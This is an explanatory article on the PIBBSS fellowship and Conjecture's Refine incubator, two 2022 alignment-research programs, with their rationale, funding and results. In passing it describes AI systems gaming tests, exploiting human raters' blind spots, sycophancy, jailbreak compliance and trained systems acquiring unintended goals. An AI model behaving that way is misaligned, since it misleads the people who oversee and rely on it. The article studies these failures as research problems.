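# PIBBSS and Refine: two 2022 programs for interdisciplinary and independent AI alignment research

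## Alignment research in 2021–2022 and the gap the programs saw

PIBBSS and Refine are programs that began in 2022 to bring new ideas into AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) paired researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and sociology with alignment researchers for a summer. Refine, an incubator run by the London company Conjecture, gave five people three months to come up with their own research agendas. It closed after that first group. PIBBSS is still running in 2026.

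A system can depart from what its designers want in ordinary ways. For example, a program that learns to write code by passing tests may find a way to pass them without doing the job its designers intended. Today a person can often catch this by reading the code. The larger worry is about systems whose work no person can reliably check, which may also be the systems whose mistakes do the most harm. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines the goal slightly more broadly, as systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. Under that definition, a system that faithfully served a malicious user would not be aligned, though it would be under the narrower one.

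### What alignment researchers worked on

Prosaic alignment is research that assumes developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods. Paul Christiano introduced the term in 2016. He proposed starting there because nobody would know how to align such a system if one were built, and building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A typical research question is how to keep the model from learning to exploit the raters' blind spots. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that the method may reinforce this behaviour.

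Conceptual alignment research clarifies what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like, mainly through argument and theory rather than experiment. For example, researchers ask what else would have to be true, if an AI system has behaved well in every test so far, before anyone could conclude that it will keep behaving well once it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. More tests of the same kind don't obviously help answer that question.

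Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents, goals, optimization and rational choice are. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the field's aim as closing the gap between idealized agents and real ones. The standard idealized agent is AIXI, a mathematical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. A real agent has limited computing power, is part of the world it reasons about, and is too small to hold a complete model of that world. One question for agent foundations is what counts as a good decision for such an agent.

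The labels "prosaic" and "conceptual" can both apply to one project, because the first describes an assumption about what advanced AI will be like and the second describes a way of working. Conjecture (2022), for example, announced that it would do both conceptual and applied research on the prosaic alignment problem, with an emphasis on language models. Agent foundations research is nearly all conceptual, and much of it does not assume that advanced AI will be built with today's methods.

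For a picture of the whole field around this time there is a survey by Kirchner and colleagues, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They collected what alignment researchers had written and said, and a good deal of it lay outside ordinary academic publishing: 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 582 entries from public wikis, 420 summaries from a single newsletter. They found rapid growth from 2012 to 2022, with several subfields emerging in parallel, and a literature so scattered that young researchers had trouble finding their way in. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarizes the five clusters they found:

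- the alignment of systems trained to act in an environment, usually by reinforcement learning
- foundational theory, with agent foundations inside it
- the alignment of "tools" such as language models
- the governance of AI
- the study of how to extract human preferences and keep AI systems from acting against them

### Why people called the field pre-paradigmatic

The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A paradigm in his sense is a shared understanding of which questions are worth asking, which methods are valid and what a good answer looks like. Researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field do not yet agree on these basics. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation written with agent foundations in mind, says that they do broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems they are investigating, but lack a common set of concepts, theories and methods for making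 progress on it.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, published in late 2021, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that finding the right way to frame alignment is part of the work. The reasons were the usual ones. People want to solve the problem in advance, but it largely hasn't happened yet and involves technology that nobody has invented. Wentworth quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed rival schools as much as nature. Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine, compared alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to compute. A reader can place a new complexity theory paper by the type of result it proves, whereas Shimi's best clue to placing a new Alignment Forum post was often the author's name.

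People often used the word without defining it. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* did not know what others meant by it and suspected that most of them had never read Kuhn. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* still presented the description as settled fact.

If the word was accurate, nobody in 2022 could say which formulation of the problem would prove useful, so it made sense to pursue several at once and accept that most would fail. Sending everyone to the leading approach would have been a large bet by people who admitted they couldn't judge the odds. Outsiders would also have contributed more than their numbers suggest, because someone who hasn't absorbed the existing framings is more likely to notice what they leave out.

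If one of the existing approaches was basically sound, the field mostly needed more people working on it, and capable people who spent a year developing their own framings were not doing that. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* leans toward this view. It argues that many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to machine-learning models, while barely anyone was working directly on scalable alignment, meaning methods that still work when a system is more capable than the people supervising it.

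Someone could take a position between these, thinking that interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) already had problems clear enough to divide among many people, but that solving them all would leave alignment unsolved. Shimi's argument in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) similarly rests on the premise that none of the current approaches appeared to yield a full solution. That premise seems more worth debating than the word "pre-paradigmatic", because if it holds, some spreading of effort makes sense even where parts of the field are orderly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which approaches alignment from mainstream machine learning, also expected that many fruitful lines of research remained unexplored, given how small the field had been until recently.

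By 2026 some alignment problems had become definite enough to hand to machines. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers kinds of failure that include sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. In its experiments, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures and beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop one. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans got only one attempt. But it required agreement on what each failure is and how to measure it, which is a fair part of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm.

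But a measured failure is a proxy for what people care about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment remains full of "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to judge, such as working out what success on a proxy implies about whether a system is aligned. Research by AI agents could survive extensive human checking, indicate that a new model is safe, and be catastrophically wrong. So the old description no longer applies to the question of how to make a given model less sycophantic, but it applies about as well as it did in 2022 to the question of whether all such fixes together would be enough.

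### How a newcomer got in

Newcomers could enter the field through mentored programs. SERI MATS, which grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, placed participants under established researchers to work on those researchers' agendas. AI Safety Camp had participants work on alignment projects, and according to Shimi, its most recent edition before Refine had moved to much the same model. He called this model the "accelerated PhD". It gives the newcomer a workable problem, regular feedback and someone who can vouch for the result. Shimi objected that the newcomer also adopts the mentor's view of the problem and then finds it hard to see the problem any other way. People who wanted to learn the subject before doing research could take a course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, but he thought it reflected the outlook of Richard Ngo, who designed its curriculum.

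The other way into the field was to publish one's own writing. Alignment researchers posted their work on two connected websites, LessWrong and the more specialized Alignment Forum. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Wentworth advised newcomers to read widely there, post their own account of the key problems and a strategy for solving them, and then apply for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applying took him about a day, and a decision took about a month. The fund wanted a convincing application, a reference from someone its managers trusted, or public writing that showed a grasp of the problem, and he expected most newcomers to need the writing. He had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant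 in late 2019. Newcomers who took this route could expect little feedback. Wentworth conceded that experienced researchers ignored most posts they didn't find promising, though they were much more likely to respond if asked directly. Shimi thought the Alignment Forum gave little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to beginners.

### Two responses

One of the two routes offered newcomers guidance along with somebody else's framing, while the other let them choose their own direction with hardly any guidance. Neither did much to reach a mid-career ecologist or linguist who had never heard of LessWrong. Wentworth thought this was a real loss. His own work on agency drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he advised newcomers to use whatever knowledge they had that others in the field didn't. Yet the field had mostly recruited undergraduates,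 who have had the least time to acquire such knowledge.

Nora Ammann and TJ organized PIBBSS to reach those other researchers. They thought that people who study brains, ecosystems or institutions already know a great deal about intelligent behavior, and that some of this knowledge might carry over to AI. PIBBSS invited evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, linguists, political economists, legal theorists and students of media, among others, to apply to spend ten to twelve weeks of summer 2022 on a project connecting their own field with AI safety. Shimi, who later started Refine, wrote the post that introduced and argued for the fellowship, which LessWrong's *PIBBSS* page dates to 18 December 2021. He was helping with the writing and credited Ammann and TJ with the ideas.

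By the following spring Shimi had joined Conjecture, a venture-backed for-profit company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in London in 2022. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, which the EA Forum describes as a decentralized collective of volunteers that built and released large language models. Conjecture's public announcement on 8 April 2022 already mentioned an incubator for new conceptual researchers that Shimi would manage. He opened applications for Refine on 15 April, almost four months after the PIBBSS post. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for both programs.

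Conjecture, which hosted Refine, expected powerful AI soon and thought that the first AI of human-level generality would probably come from modern machine-learning architectures. Someone with those beliefs might well put every available person on prosaic alignment, but Conjecture's founders also wanted the field to become more pluralist. One of the research directions in the company's announcement was to revisit approaches that others had abandoned too quickly.

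Shimi thought Refine was still needed alongside PIBBSS. In his Conjecture post of July 2022 he wrote that PIBBSS aimed at diversification but would not necessarily produce new conceptual researchers or even new approaches, though its fellows could be strong candidates for later Refine cohorts. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) restates his own aim as creating more conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". PIBBSS expected new ideas to come from what fellows had learned in other disciplines, with an alignment researcher to judge whether they applied, so its organizers sought people with graduate-level research experience in those disciplines. They also sent the call to a computational-biology mailing list, under the title *What can we learn from biological and social systems*. Refine relied on the participants themselves for novelty, so Shimi looked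 for original and persistent thinkers from any field, and people who had spent years reading about alignment were as welcome to apply as complete outsiders.

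## Why PIBBSS looked to natural and social systems

PIBBSS's organizers believed that brains, ecosystems and markets behave intelligently for partly the same reasons, and that advanced AI systems would too. The PIBBSS call for 2022 therefore gave the program's aim as "knowledge transfer", meaning the use of a concept, model or result from one discipline to make progress on a question in alignment. Shimi's December 2021 post gave a first version of the argument. Ammann developed it in two posts, dated 23 August and 21 October 2022 on LessWrong, and started a series, *Thoughts in Philosophy of Science of AI Alignment*, partly to examine the assumptions behind PIBBSS.

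### Learning about AI from other intelligent systems

Shimi's post began with the question of how alien animals might live, the subject of a book by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum. With no alien animals to study, Kershenbaum assumed that they would have evolved by natural selection and used animals on Earth to work out what that implies. He expected clearer answers about what aliens do than about what they look like, because an organism's function depends less on the details of its environment than its form does.

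Alignment researchers have a similar problem, which Ammann called "epistemic access". Since the systems they worry about most don't exist yet, they have to study something else and argue that their findings apply to those systems. Many study current machine-learning systems. Others start from idealized agents, as in much of agent foundations, and have trouble checking their conclusions against anything observable. Ammann's third option was to study "intelligence-in-the-wild", meaning natural and social systems that already behave intelligently. Ammann thought alignment researchers used this option least.

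Studying natural and social systems would help only if two things were true. Intelligent behavior has to be a real phenomenon that people can observe, rather than a name for a collection of unrelated abilities. At least some of its principles also have to hold across different materials and scales, so that a finding about cells or firms can apply to software. Ammann did not claim that all of them do. Some differences between a natural system and an AI system make a conclusion about the first fail for the second. Ammann expected to learn at least as much from these disanalogies as from similarities, since they help show which features of intelligence belong to a particular kind of system.

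Ammann drew on Herbert Simon's book *The Sciences of the Artificial* to explain why the same principle can hold in systems made of different materials. Simon observed that very different mechanisms can do the same job, and that people usually care about only a few properties of a system. If those properties come from how the parts are organized, most of the detail inside the parts doesn't matter. For example, electricity from a nuclear plant obeys the same equations as electricity from a coal plant. Ammann concluded that researchers can use an analogy to the extent that the two systems do the same job and the question doesn't depend on the details that differ.

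Electricity is a favorable example because physicists already have equations for it. Nobody has an equivalent for intelligence, and Ammann described the whole approach as a bet, an unproven research direction that looks promising enough to try for a few months. *The space of systems and the space of maps*, which draws partly on Ammann's ideas, gives another reason to try it. Nobody knows what kind of system a dangerous AI would be, so it makes sense to look for concepts general enough to cover whatever developers end up building. Ideally, these concepts would also cover people and human groups, because researchers want to align AI with them.

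Ammann's main evidence that the approach could yield more than philosophy was the work of biologist Michael Levin. Levin's laboratory treats the growth of a body as a kind of problem-solving, in which cells work towards a particular anatomy and adjust when disturbed. On this view, intelligence is some degree of competence at reaching a goal when circumstances change, and doesn't require a brain. The laboratory has used these ideas in synthetic biology, robotics and medicine. That is good evidence that the ideas are useful in biology, but it doesn't show whether they are useful for neural networks.

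Other scientists have pursued similar questions without alignment as their main purpose. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe Diverse Intelligence, a field that studies organisms, robots and AI systems together. *Candidate Principles of Intelligence*, from the academic research program Science of Intelligence, presents a position close to Ammann's. Some of its candidate principles seem to be present in all intelligent systems, while others need not be.

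### Why the work needed two people

Alignment researchers were already borrowing from other disciplines. Shimi's examples included Andrew Critch, who used sociological ideas about social structure and individual choice to think about failures involving many AI systems, and John Wentworth, who compared logic gates, temperature and city maps to understand what an abstraction is. Steve Byrnes used neuroscience more literally, because he thought the first human-level AI might work like a brain.

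Doing this well is a lot of work for one person. A researcher has to know both alignment and the other field in detail, recognize which of the field's ideas are relevant, check that the analogy holds closely enough to support a conclusion, and find where it fails. Ammann called this "epistemic translation". Byrnes had more or less learned neuroscience for the purpose, but few others had the time. Most people who already knew the other field had no professional reason to work on alignment. PIBBSS paired fellows with mentors to divide this work between them.

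Shimi thought it was natural to choose topics by the system studied, since several disciplines may study the same system from different angles. His tentative list consisted of evolution and ecology, brains, languages and media, social structures and institutions, and engines. PIBBSS wanted systems whose study had a long tradition of results and sound research standards, and which alignment researchers had drawn on less than their likely value warranted.

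### What conceptual research can produce

A fellow may spend a summer on an analogy and produce nothing a developer could use. In August 2022, Ammann and TJ wrote a post on why such work might still count as progress. Ammann finished it at a blog-post day organized by Refine. They described four kinds of "epistemic artefact", their term for the insights that conceptual alignment research can yield.

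- **Clearer concepts.** Researchers argue about whether AI systems will have goals or seek power, and they can't get far while they are confused about what agency, goals and power are.
- **Risk scenarios.** A scenario describes a way in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and the mechanism behind it. Developers can then guard against that mechanism, or notice that a proposed safeguard doesn't address it.
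- **Target behavior.** Someone has to say what a safe system would do. Corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, is one candidate. Truthfulness is another, and it has the advantage that researchers might define it without first settling what people value.
- **Alignment proposals.** These are full plans for building advanced AI safely, and they combine the other three.

Only a proposal could solve the problem directly, but Ammann and TJ didn't think that researchers should all start there or work through the list in order. Someone studying a risk scenario may discover that the concept of agency they are using doesn't fit, and go back to fix it. A better concept of agency may then expose a flaw in a proposal. The post was partly meant to reassure people whose work on concepts felt remote from the real problem. It is less useful for deciding which concepts to work on, because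 almost any piece of theory clarifies something, and most clarifications will never affect a plan for building safe AI.

### The research map

Ammann and TJ also drew up a research map for PIBBSS, based on conversations with mentors about the interdisciplinary questions that interested them. According to PIBBSS, the map had six clusters. The questions below come from the organizers' project proposals, posts and retreat discussions, and they match the clusters only approximately.

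| Cluster | A question it could include |
|---|---|
| Understanding and Interpreting Minds and Cognition | Which parts of human behavior can reinforcement learning not explain? |
| Safe Interfaces to Human Preferences | What separates an AI system that assists someone from one that manipulates them? |
| Processes of Knowledge Production and Reflection | Is science as a whole a goal-directed process? |
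| Social and Economic Coordination | Would plentiful computing power favor many specialized AI services over a few general agents? |
| Evolutionary Selection for X | Do organisms tolerate mutations because selection favors tolerance, or because tolerant designs are common? |
| Information and Goals in Autonomous Behavior | How do cells without a brain work towards a goal such as a correctly formed body? |

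Patrick Butlin raised the question about reinforcement learning. Psychologists and neuroscientists often model people and animals as reinforcement learners. If the model is right, artificial reinforcement learners are in some sense the same kind of thing as people. But preliminary evidence suggested that the model fails for social learning, where people learn from others' evaluations of what they do. That would be a problem for alignment, since reinforcement learning from human feedback also relies on people's evaluations.

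The question about specialized services came from Jan Kulveit and drew on ecology. Tropical rainforests have a great deal of energy flowing through them and many species, a lot of which feed in fairly simple ways. Places with little energy have fewer species, and several of those are more versatile at finding food. Alignment researchers had been debating whether advanced AI would take the form of general agents or of an ecosystem of narrow services. If the ecological pattern held for AI, abundant computing power might favor narrow services. Before applying the pattern to AI, the proposed project would have checked whether it holds in deserts, mountains and oceans, and whether ecologists' formal models can explain it.

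### Natural selection as a model for training

The first example in Shimi's post compared human evolution with machine-learning training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had used this comparison to explain mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it produced people with many different goals. Few of them care much about copying their genes, and many use contraception. Training favors changes to a network that improve its score, and it might likewise produce a system whose goals don't include a high score.

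The analogy between evolution and neural network training requires very little biology. It relies mainly on the fact that both processes select on results. A taste for sugar led human ancestors to nutritious food, so they didn't need to desire nutrition itself. Once people could buy sweets, the same taste often led them to food with little nutrition. Similarly, if a network does well in training, its developers can't infer that it has the goal they intended, because a different goal might have produced the same behavior.

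Drawing stronger conclusions requires checking the comparison more closely, which teachers of evolution do with analogy tables. One table in *Educational potential of teaching evolution as an interdisciplinary science* compares how traits vary, are selected and are passed on in genetic evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning. A similar table for training shows several disanalogies.

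| | Natural selection | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mutation and recombination, which don't aim at improvement | An algorithm that calculates which small changes to the network would improve its score |
| What competes | Many organisms living at the same time | Usually nothing: developers adjust one network over and over |
| What changes | Genes, which guide the growth of a brain that then learns for itself | The numerical weights that produce the network's behavior |
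| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | Developers, who can change it or stop |

Mutations are random, but selection among many of them gives evolution a direction. Under simplifying assumptions, a standard equation in quantitative genetics shows that a population's average traits move in the direction that increases fitness fastest, except that traits with more genetic variation move further. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. At this level of description the two processes have very similar mathematics, which makes the analogy much closer than most. But the equation only describes the direction of change, so we can't tell from it whether the product will have goals, or which ones.

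The difference between genes and weights is more serious. A genome is far too small to contain what an adult knows, so evolution could shape human goals only loosely, through basic drives and a brain that learns the rest. Training acts directly on the weights that produce a network's behavior, and developers can test the network and train it again. One could reasonably expect them to have finer control over its goals than evolution had over human ones. The human case is therefore decent evidence that selection on results can produce something with other goals, but poor evidence about how often that will happen in training or how far those goals will be from the intended ones.

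### Telling a parallel from a metaphor

OpenEvo's *The learning-evolution analogy*, which covers machine learning, human learning and evolution, argues that there is no single best way to map one onto another. Anyone who proposes a mapping has to justify it for their particular purpose. A good first step is to restate the conclusion without the borrowed terms, as in "good results in training don't reveal the goal", and check that it still makes a claim, since otherwise the comparison was a metaphor.

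The restated claim should then yield a prediction about AI systems that could turn out false. For example, researchers could train an agent in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, and then move the cheese. If the agent still runs to the corner, it has learned something other than what they wanted. They could also test the supposed cause by varying the cheese's location during training. Running to the corner would no longer earn a good score, so the habit should disappear. Results like these would support the claim without any appeal to evolution. Ammann thought that an analogy could only begin an investigation, and that researchers would eventually need experiments or formal theory.

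In some cases the biology is unsettled, as in TJ's proposal on why organisms tolerate mutations. Some biologists think tolerant designs are so common that a random search would probably find one. Others think selection favored tolerance because organisms kept facing mutations and changing environments. These explanations lead to different predictions about neural networks. If tolerant designs are common, a network should tolerate small changes to its weights even if nothing disturbed it in training. If tolerance comes from selection, it should appear mainly in networks that were disturbed in training.

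TJ hoped the answer would help developers train models that are both robust and corrigible. It seems less likely to help with corrigibility, because a robust organism keeps working the same way despite changes, while a corrigible system lets developers change it. A system with very robust goals might be harder to correct.

### Objections and the organizers' replies

Shimi listed several ways the program could fail. The most obvious was that fellows would produce shallow analogies, which would be useless at best and could leave people more confused. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already condemned one class of them, attempts to use biology to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Shimi answered that the fellow would know the natural system well enough to expose a shallow comparison, and the mentor would "eventually" notice if it misdescribed AI. If both missed the problem, people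 in their wider research communities might catch it. PIBBSS also held sessions on disanalogies at its first retreat, and on what Shimi called epistemological vigilance, which means checking whether ways of producing knowledge that work in other fields still work for alignment. These checks seem likely to catch plain errors, but they are less reassuring where nobody yet knows how advanced AI will work, because then the mentor can't tell whether a comparison misdescribes it.

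The PIBBSS organizers said they were skeptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it". They wanted each project to explore a specific research bet, or at least to have a specific reason for thinking the topic interesting. They had mentors propose the projects so that someone in alignment would already want the answer before a fellow spent a summer on it. Shimi openly used a mentor's enthusiasm as a stand-in for a project's value. He expected most attempts to fail and thought that a small fraction of successes would make up for them. Having mentors propose the projects is in some tension with PIBBSS's hope that outsiders would notice what the field had overlooked, because mentors are unlikely to propose projects on things they have overlooked themselves.

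Some people accept that the analogies can be sound but doubt that they will help in time. An idea from ecology might improve the theory of agency, which might help someone specify what an AI system should do, which might help a developer years later. The organizers agreed with much of this. Looking back on 2022, they described the impact of work on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds as "mostly indirect", through better foresight about AI and later research on specification and interpretability. clem_acs, who later led the fellowship, gave the best reply, arguing that a better understanding of agency, minds and learning would be valuable in many possible futures, including ones where AI doesn't improve itself explosively. Clem also thought that such work benefits greatly from contact with experiments and was very likely to inform prosaic alignment soon. Later work that applied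 computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to transformers is the kind of example that would support this reply. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a couple of years could still accept all of this and prefer to fund other work.

The last objection is about the difficulty of teaching alignment. Shimi admitted that it is hard to learn, especially for people from outside computer science, and that collaboration across fields might simply be too difficult in most cases. His only reply was that the fellowship would help to find out. The difficulty turned out to depend on the topic. The organizers found that a philosopher or complexity scientist already shared much of the vocabulary of agent foundations, whereas prosaic alignment, the hardest area for transfer in 2022, required new vocabulary and more knowledge of machine learning than they had managed to teach. They planned to add lessons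 on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability. For prosaic projects, they would also favor applicants who already knew some machine learning, which would reduce the teaching needed but make it harder for complete outsiders to get in.

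## The 2022 PIBBSS fellowship: design and reported results

The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for twelve weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Only four of the fellows had taken part in technical discussion of AI risk before, so the organizers had to recruit people who weren't looking for the program and teach them a new subject while leaving enough time for research.

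### Finding the fellows

The organizers set an application deadline of 16 January 2022, then extended it by a week. In between, PIBBSS held an online question-and-answer session for anyone unsure whether to apply. Three partners helped with the program: Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and a similar Swiss initiative.

PIBBSS also paid for referrals. In *PIBBSS Fellowship*, Anna Gajdova (2022), one of the organizers, offered $500 for each referred applicant who got a place and $100 for each one who reached an interview. The referrer had to be either the first person to tell the applicant about the fellowship or the main reason the applicant applied. Gajdova expected most of the bounties to go to people who had simply told a friend. This seems like a sensible way to reach researchers, such as ecologists, who have never read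 LessWrong but know someone who does.

PIBBSS received applications from 121 people. It invited about 60 of them to do a work task and about 40 to an interview, and 20 people accepted places. Gajdova had expected between 5 and 15 fellows, so the organizers needed more money. The original award was $305,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from the second half of 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list a second grant of $180,200, made in June 2022, for the additional fellows and a local residency. The two grants come to about $24,000 per fellow. A full stipend of $3,000 a month accounts for roughly $9,000 of that, which leaves about $15,000 for everything else, including retreats, travel and office space.

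Evan Hubinger evaluated the original grant. The case for the program had used his comparison of evolution with machine-learning training. He recommended the grant mainly because a strong group of mentors wanted to take part. His biggest concern was that people with little background in AI safety might do a summer's work and then leave. But he thought the field badly needed such people, and that the fund would at least learn how many stayed.

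By a rough count, five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, one from chemistry and one from computational social science. Six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk. Ten knew about it but hadn't followed the technical discussions.

Judging by who applied, the organizers thought they had done well at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, and acceptably with biologists and computational social scientists. They thought they had done badly with the theoretical social sciences, such as legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology, and called this a missed opportunity. PIBBSS had specifically asked for legal theorists and political economists, but the four sample projects it published in December 2021 came from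 ecology, evolutionary biology, sociolinguistics and cognitive science. Legal theorists therefore had no sample project in their own field, which probably made them harder to recruit.

The organizers also accepted some fairly junior people. Fellows with little research experience tended to struggle and needed more structure than the program gave them. PIBBSS decided it would be less likely to accept such applicants in future, although it still thought some would be worth taking.

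### A fellow's summer

Each fellow's mentor was an alignment researcher who wanted to explore a question that called for the fellow's expertise. There were 20 fellows and 14 mentors, so a fellow might share a mentor.

Fellows started before June with a six-week reading group on AI risk. Sahil Kulshrestha suggested the "deep read" format for the sessions and ran them. The organizers were pleased with the result and later considered offering the course to natural and social scientists outside the fellowship.

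The fellows began the summer with a retreat outside Oxford. Some sessions covered the standard arguments about AI risk, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as money and computing power. Introductory lectures covered information theory and reinforcement learning theory, which were probably new to a philosopher of science, though a neuroscientist may well have known some of the material. Other sessions compared the AI systems that developers might build, which could differ in how capable they are and how strongly they pursue goals. Between sessions, the fellows argued about what it means for a system to have a goal.

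Fellows could do their research from anywhere or work together in a shared office in Prague. PIBBSS paid travel costs, so they could also visit their mentors. The organizers checked in with each fellow every week and helped with the research, though some fellows got much more of this help than others. There was a talk roughly every two weeks. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, spoke about shard theory, which holds that training may give a system many drives that apply in different situations rather than one overall goal. Simon DeDeo spoke about the theory of explanations, and Michael Levin about agency at different levels of a living body.

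A few weeks before the fellowship ended, the fellows met again near Prague to present their work and get feedback. The organizers timed this retreat to fall next to the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, a four-day event planned for 150 people and also funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. By then the fellows knew enough to disagree productively. They practiced "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement was over whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thought than in the behavior of cells. This matters for PIBBSS because a sharp difference would limit what anyone could learn about minds from cells.

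Peter Eckersley, one of the mentors, died near the end of the program. The organizers remembered him as a friend and colleague.

### What the organizers concluded

Before the fellowship, the organizers had hoped that it would produce useful insights for mentors and the wider field, and that it would attract talented people to alignment or AI governance. They also wanted to build lasting links with other disciplines. Finally, they wanted to find out whether this kind of research was worth supporting at all. In December 2022, about three months after the fellowship ended, PIBBSS published a retrospective with these results:

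| Result | Figure | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Made interesting progress on a promising research program | At least 6–10 of 20 fellows | Organizers |
| Gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment | At least 11–15 of 20 fellows | Organizers |
| Were significantly affected in a way that wouldn't have happened otherwise | 12 of 20 fellows | Organizers |
| Found mentoring at least as good a use of time as the alternative | 8 of 10 mentors who answered | Mentors |
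| Found mentoring a better use of time than the alternative | 6 of 10 mentors who answered | Mentors |

The organizers concluded that the program had been worthwhile and applied for funding to run it again. They had a stake in that conclusion, and three of the five figures are their own estimates. But they knew the fellows and projects far better than any outsider could have, and they wrote at length about what had gone wrong. They estimated that perhaps a third to a half of the fellows had made interesting progress, which is probably less than they would have claimed if they had been trying to flatter the program.

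The figure for exposure is less impressive than it looks, because every fellow could attend six weeks of reading sessions and two retreats about AI risk, and one might have expected nearly all the newcomers to qualify. Sixteen fellows arrived without technical exposure. If 11 to 15 of them gained it, one to five didn't get much out of the teaching. The organizers still thought they had done better than expected at introducing AI risk to people who started far from it.

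The figure of 12 fellows in the third row is the organizers' estimate of the program's counterfactual impact, meaning what wouldn't have happened without it. PIBBSS reported no comparison group and based the estimate mainly on the fact that many of these fellows had known little or nothing about alignment beforehand. That is a good reason to think they wouldn't otherwise have spent the summer on alignment, but a much weaker reason to think they went on to do valuable research that nobody else would have done.

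The organizers could have made a rough comparison by asking the about 20 people who reached the interview stage but didn't join the fellowship what they were working on a year later. The two groups would have differed from the start, since the organizers presumably chose the applicants they thought most promising. Even so, it would have been useful to know if half of the others had started working on alignment without the fellowship.

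The mentors' answers are the best evidence that the program was useful, because their time was scarce and they knew what else they could have done with it. Four of the 14 didn't answer. Even if all four had been disappointed, a majority would still have found mentoring at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, though fewer than half would have found it better. The mentors said they had mainly gained new perspectives on their own research directions, contact with possible collaborators, and concrete research progress. They had chosen to take part because the topics interested them, so they weren't neutral.

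PIBBSS tentatively considered running part of a later program with less help from mentors, because mentors were scarce. Fellows would instead get more support from the organizers, one another and junior AI researchers. This would let more people take part but weaken one of the program's protections against shallow analogies.

The organizers said that they hadn't seen Hubinger's worry about people leaving confirmed, but that three months was largely too short a time to tell. Some fellows had changed their research direction, some had taken jobs, and some had begun helping others enter the field. The program had also produced three to five lasting collaborations. The organizers suspected that much of the value might come from a few exceptional cases, such as a senior scholar who took up alignment because of the fellowship. If so, one such person could matter more than whether 6 or 10 of the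 20 fellows benefited, and counting those who benefited is a poor way to measure the program.

### Results by research area

PIBBSS divided the fellows' work into six areas. The project counts add up to 18, and the numbers of fellows are approximate.

| Area | Projects | Fellows | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 4 | 5 | What agency, optimization and cognition are |
| Alignment of complex systems | 3 | 4 | Adaptive behavior in systems of many types and sizes |
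| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and the moral status of digital ones |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Theory about advanced machine-learning systems, including how they learn values and whether they deceive |
| Socio-technical ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of machine learning on knowledge and society |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Machine-learning experiments and engineering |

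Agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds together had nine projects, half of the total. The organizers thought these areas had produced valuable progress most consistently, and that roughly half of their projects, or four or five, had gained "research momentum". This is a modest standard, since it means only that the work seemed to be progressing. But half is a respectable rate for twelve-week attempts at unproven ideas, and the organizers had expected many to fail.

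These projects had an easier task than the rest, because the fellows already shared much of the vocabulary of the alignment researchers they worked with. PIBBSS described its contribution to them as gently pressing fellows to choose the versions of their questions that mattered for alignment. That may be a good way to get useful research done, but these projects are weaker evidence that knowledge can move between distant fields, because the fields involved were already fairly close.

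The foundations of prosaic alignment were a harder test. Fellows tried to apply cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to interpretability, network training, and how abilities grow with model size. To explain something about deep learning, an evolutionary biologist first has to decide what in a network corresponds to a gene, an organism or a population. Several answers are possible, and a result from biology may hold under one and fail under another. The organizers thought nobody yet understood these correspondences well enough, so fellows had to invent much of the vocabulary before they could use what they knew.

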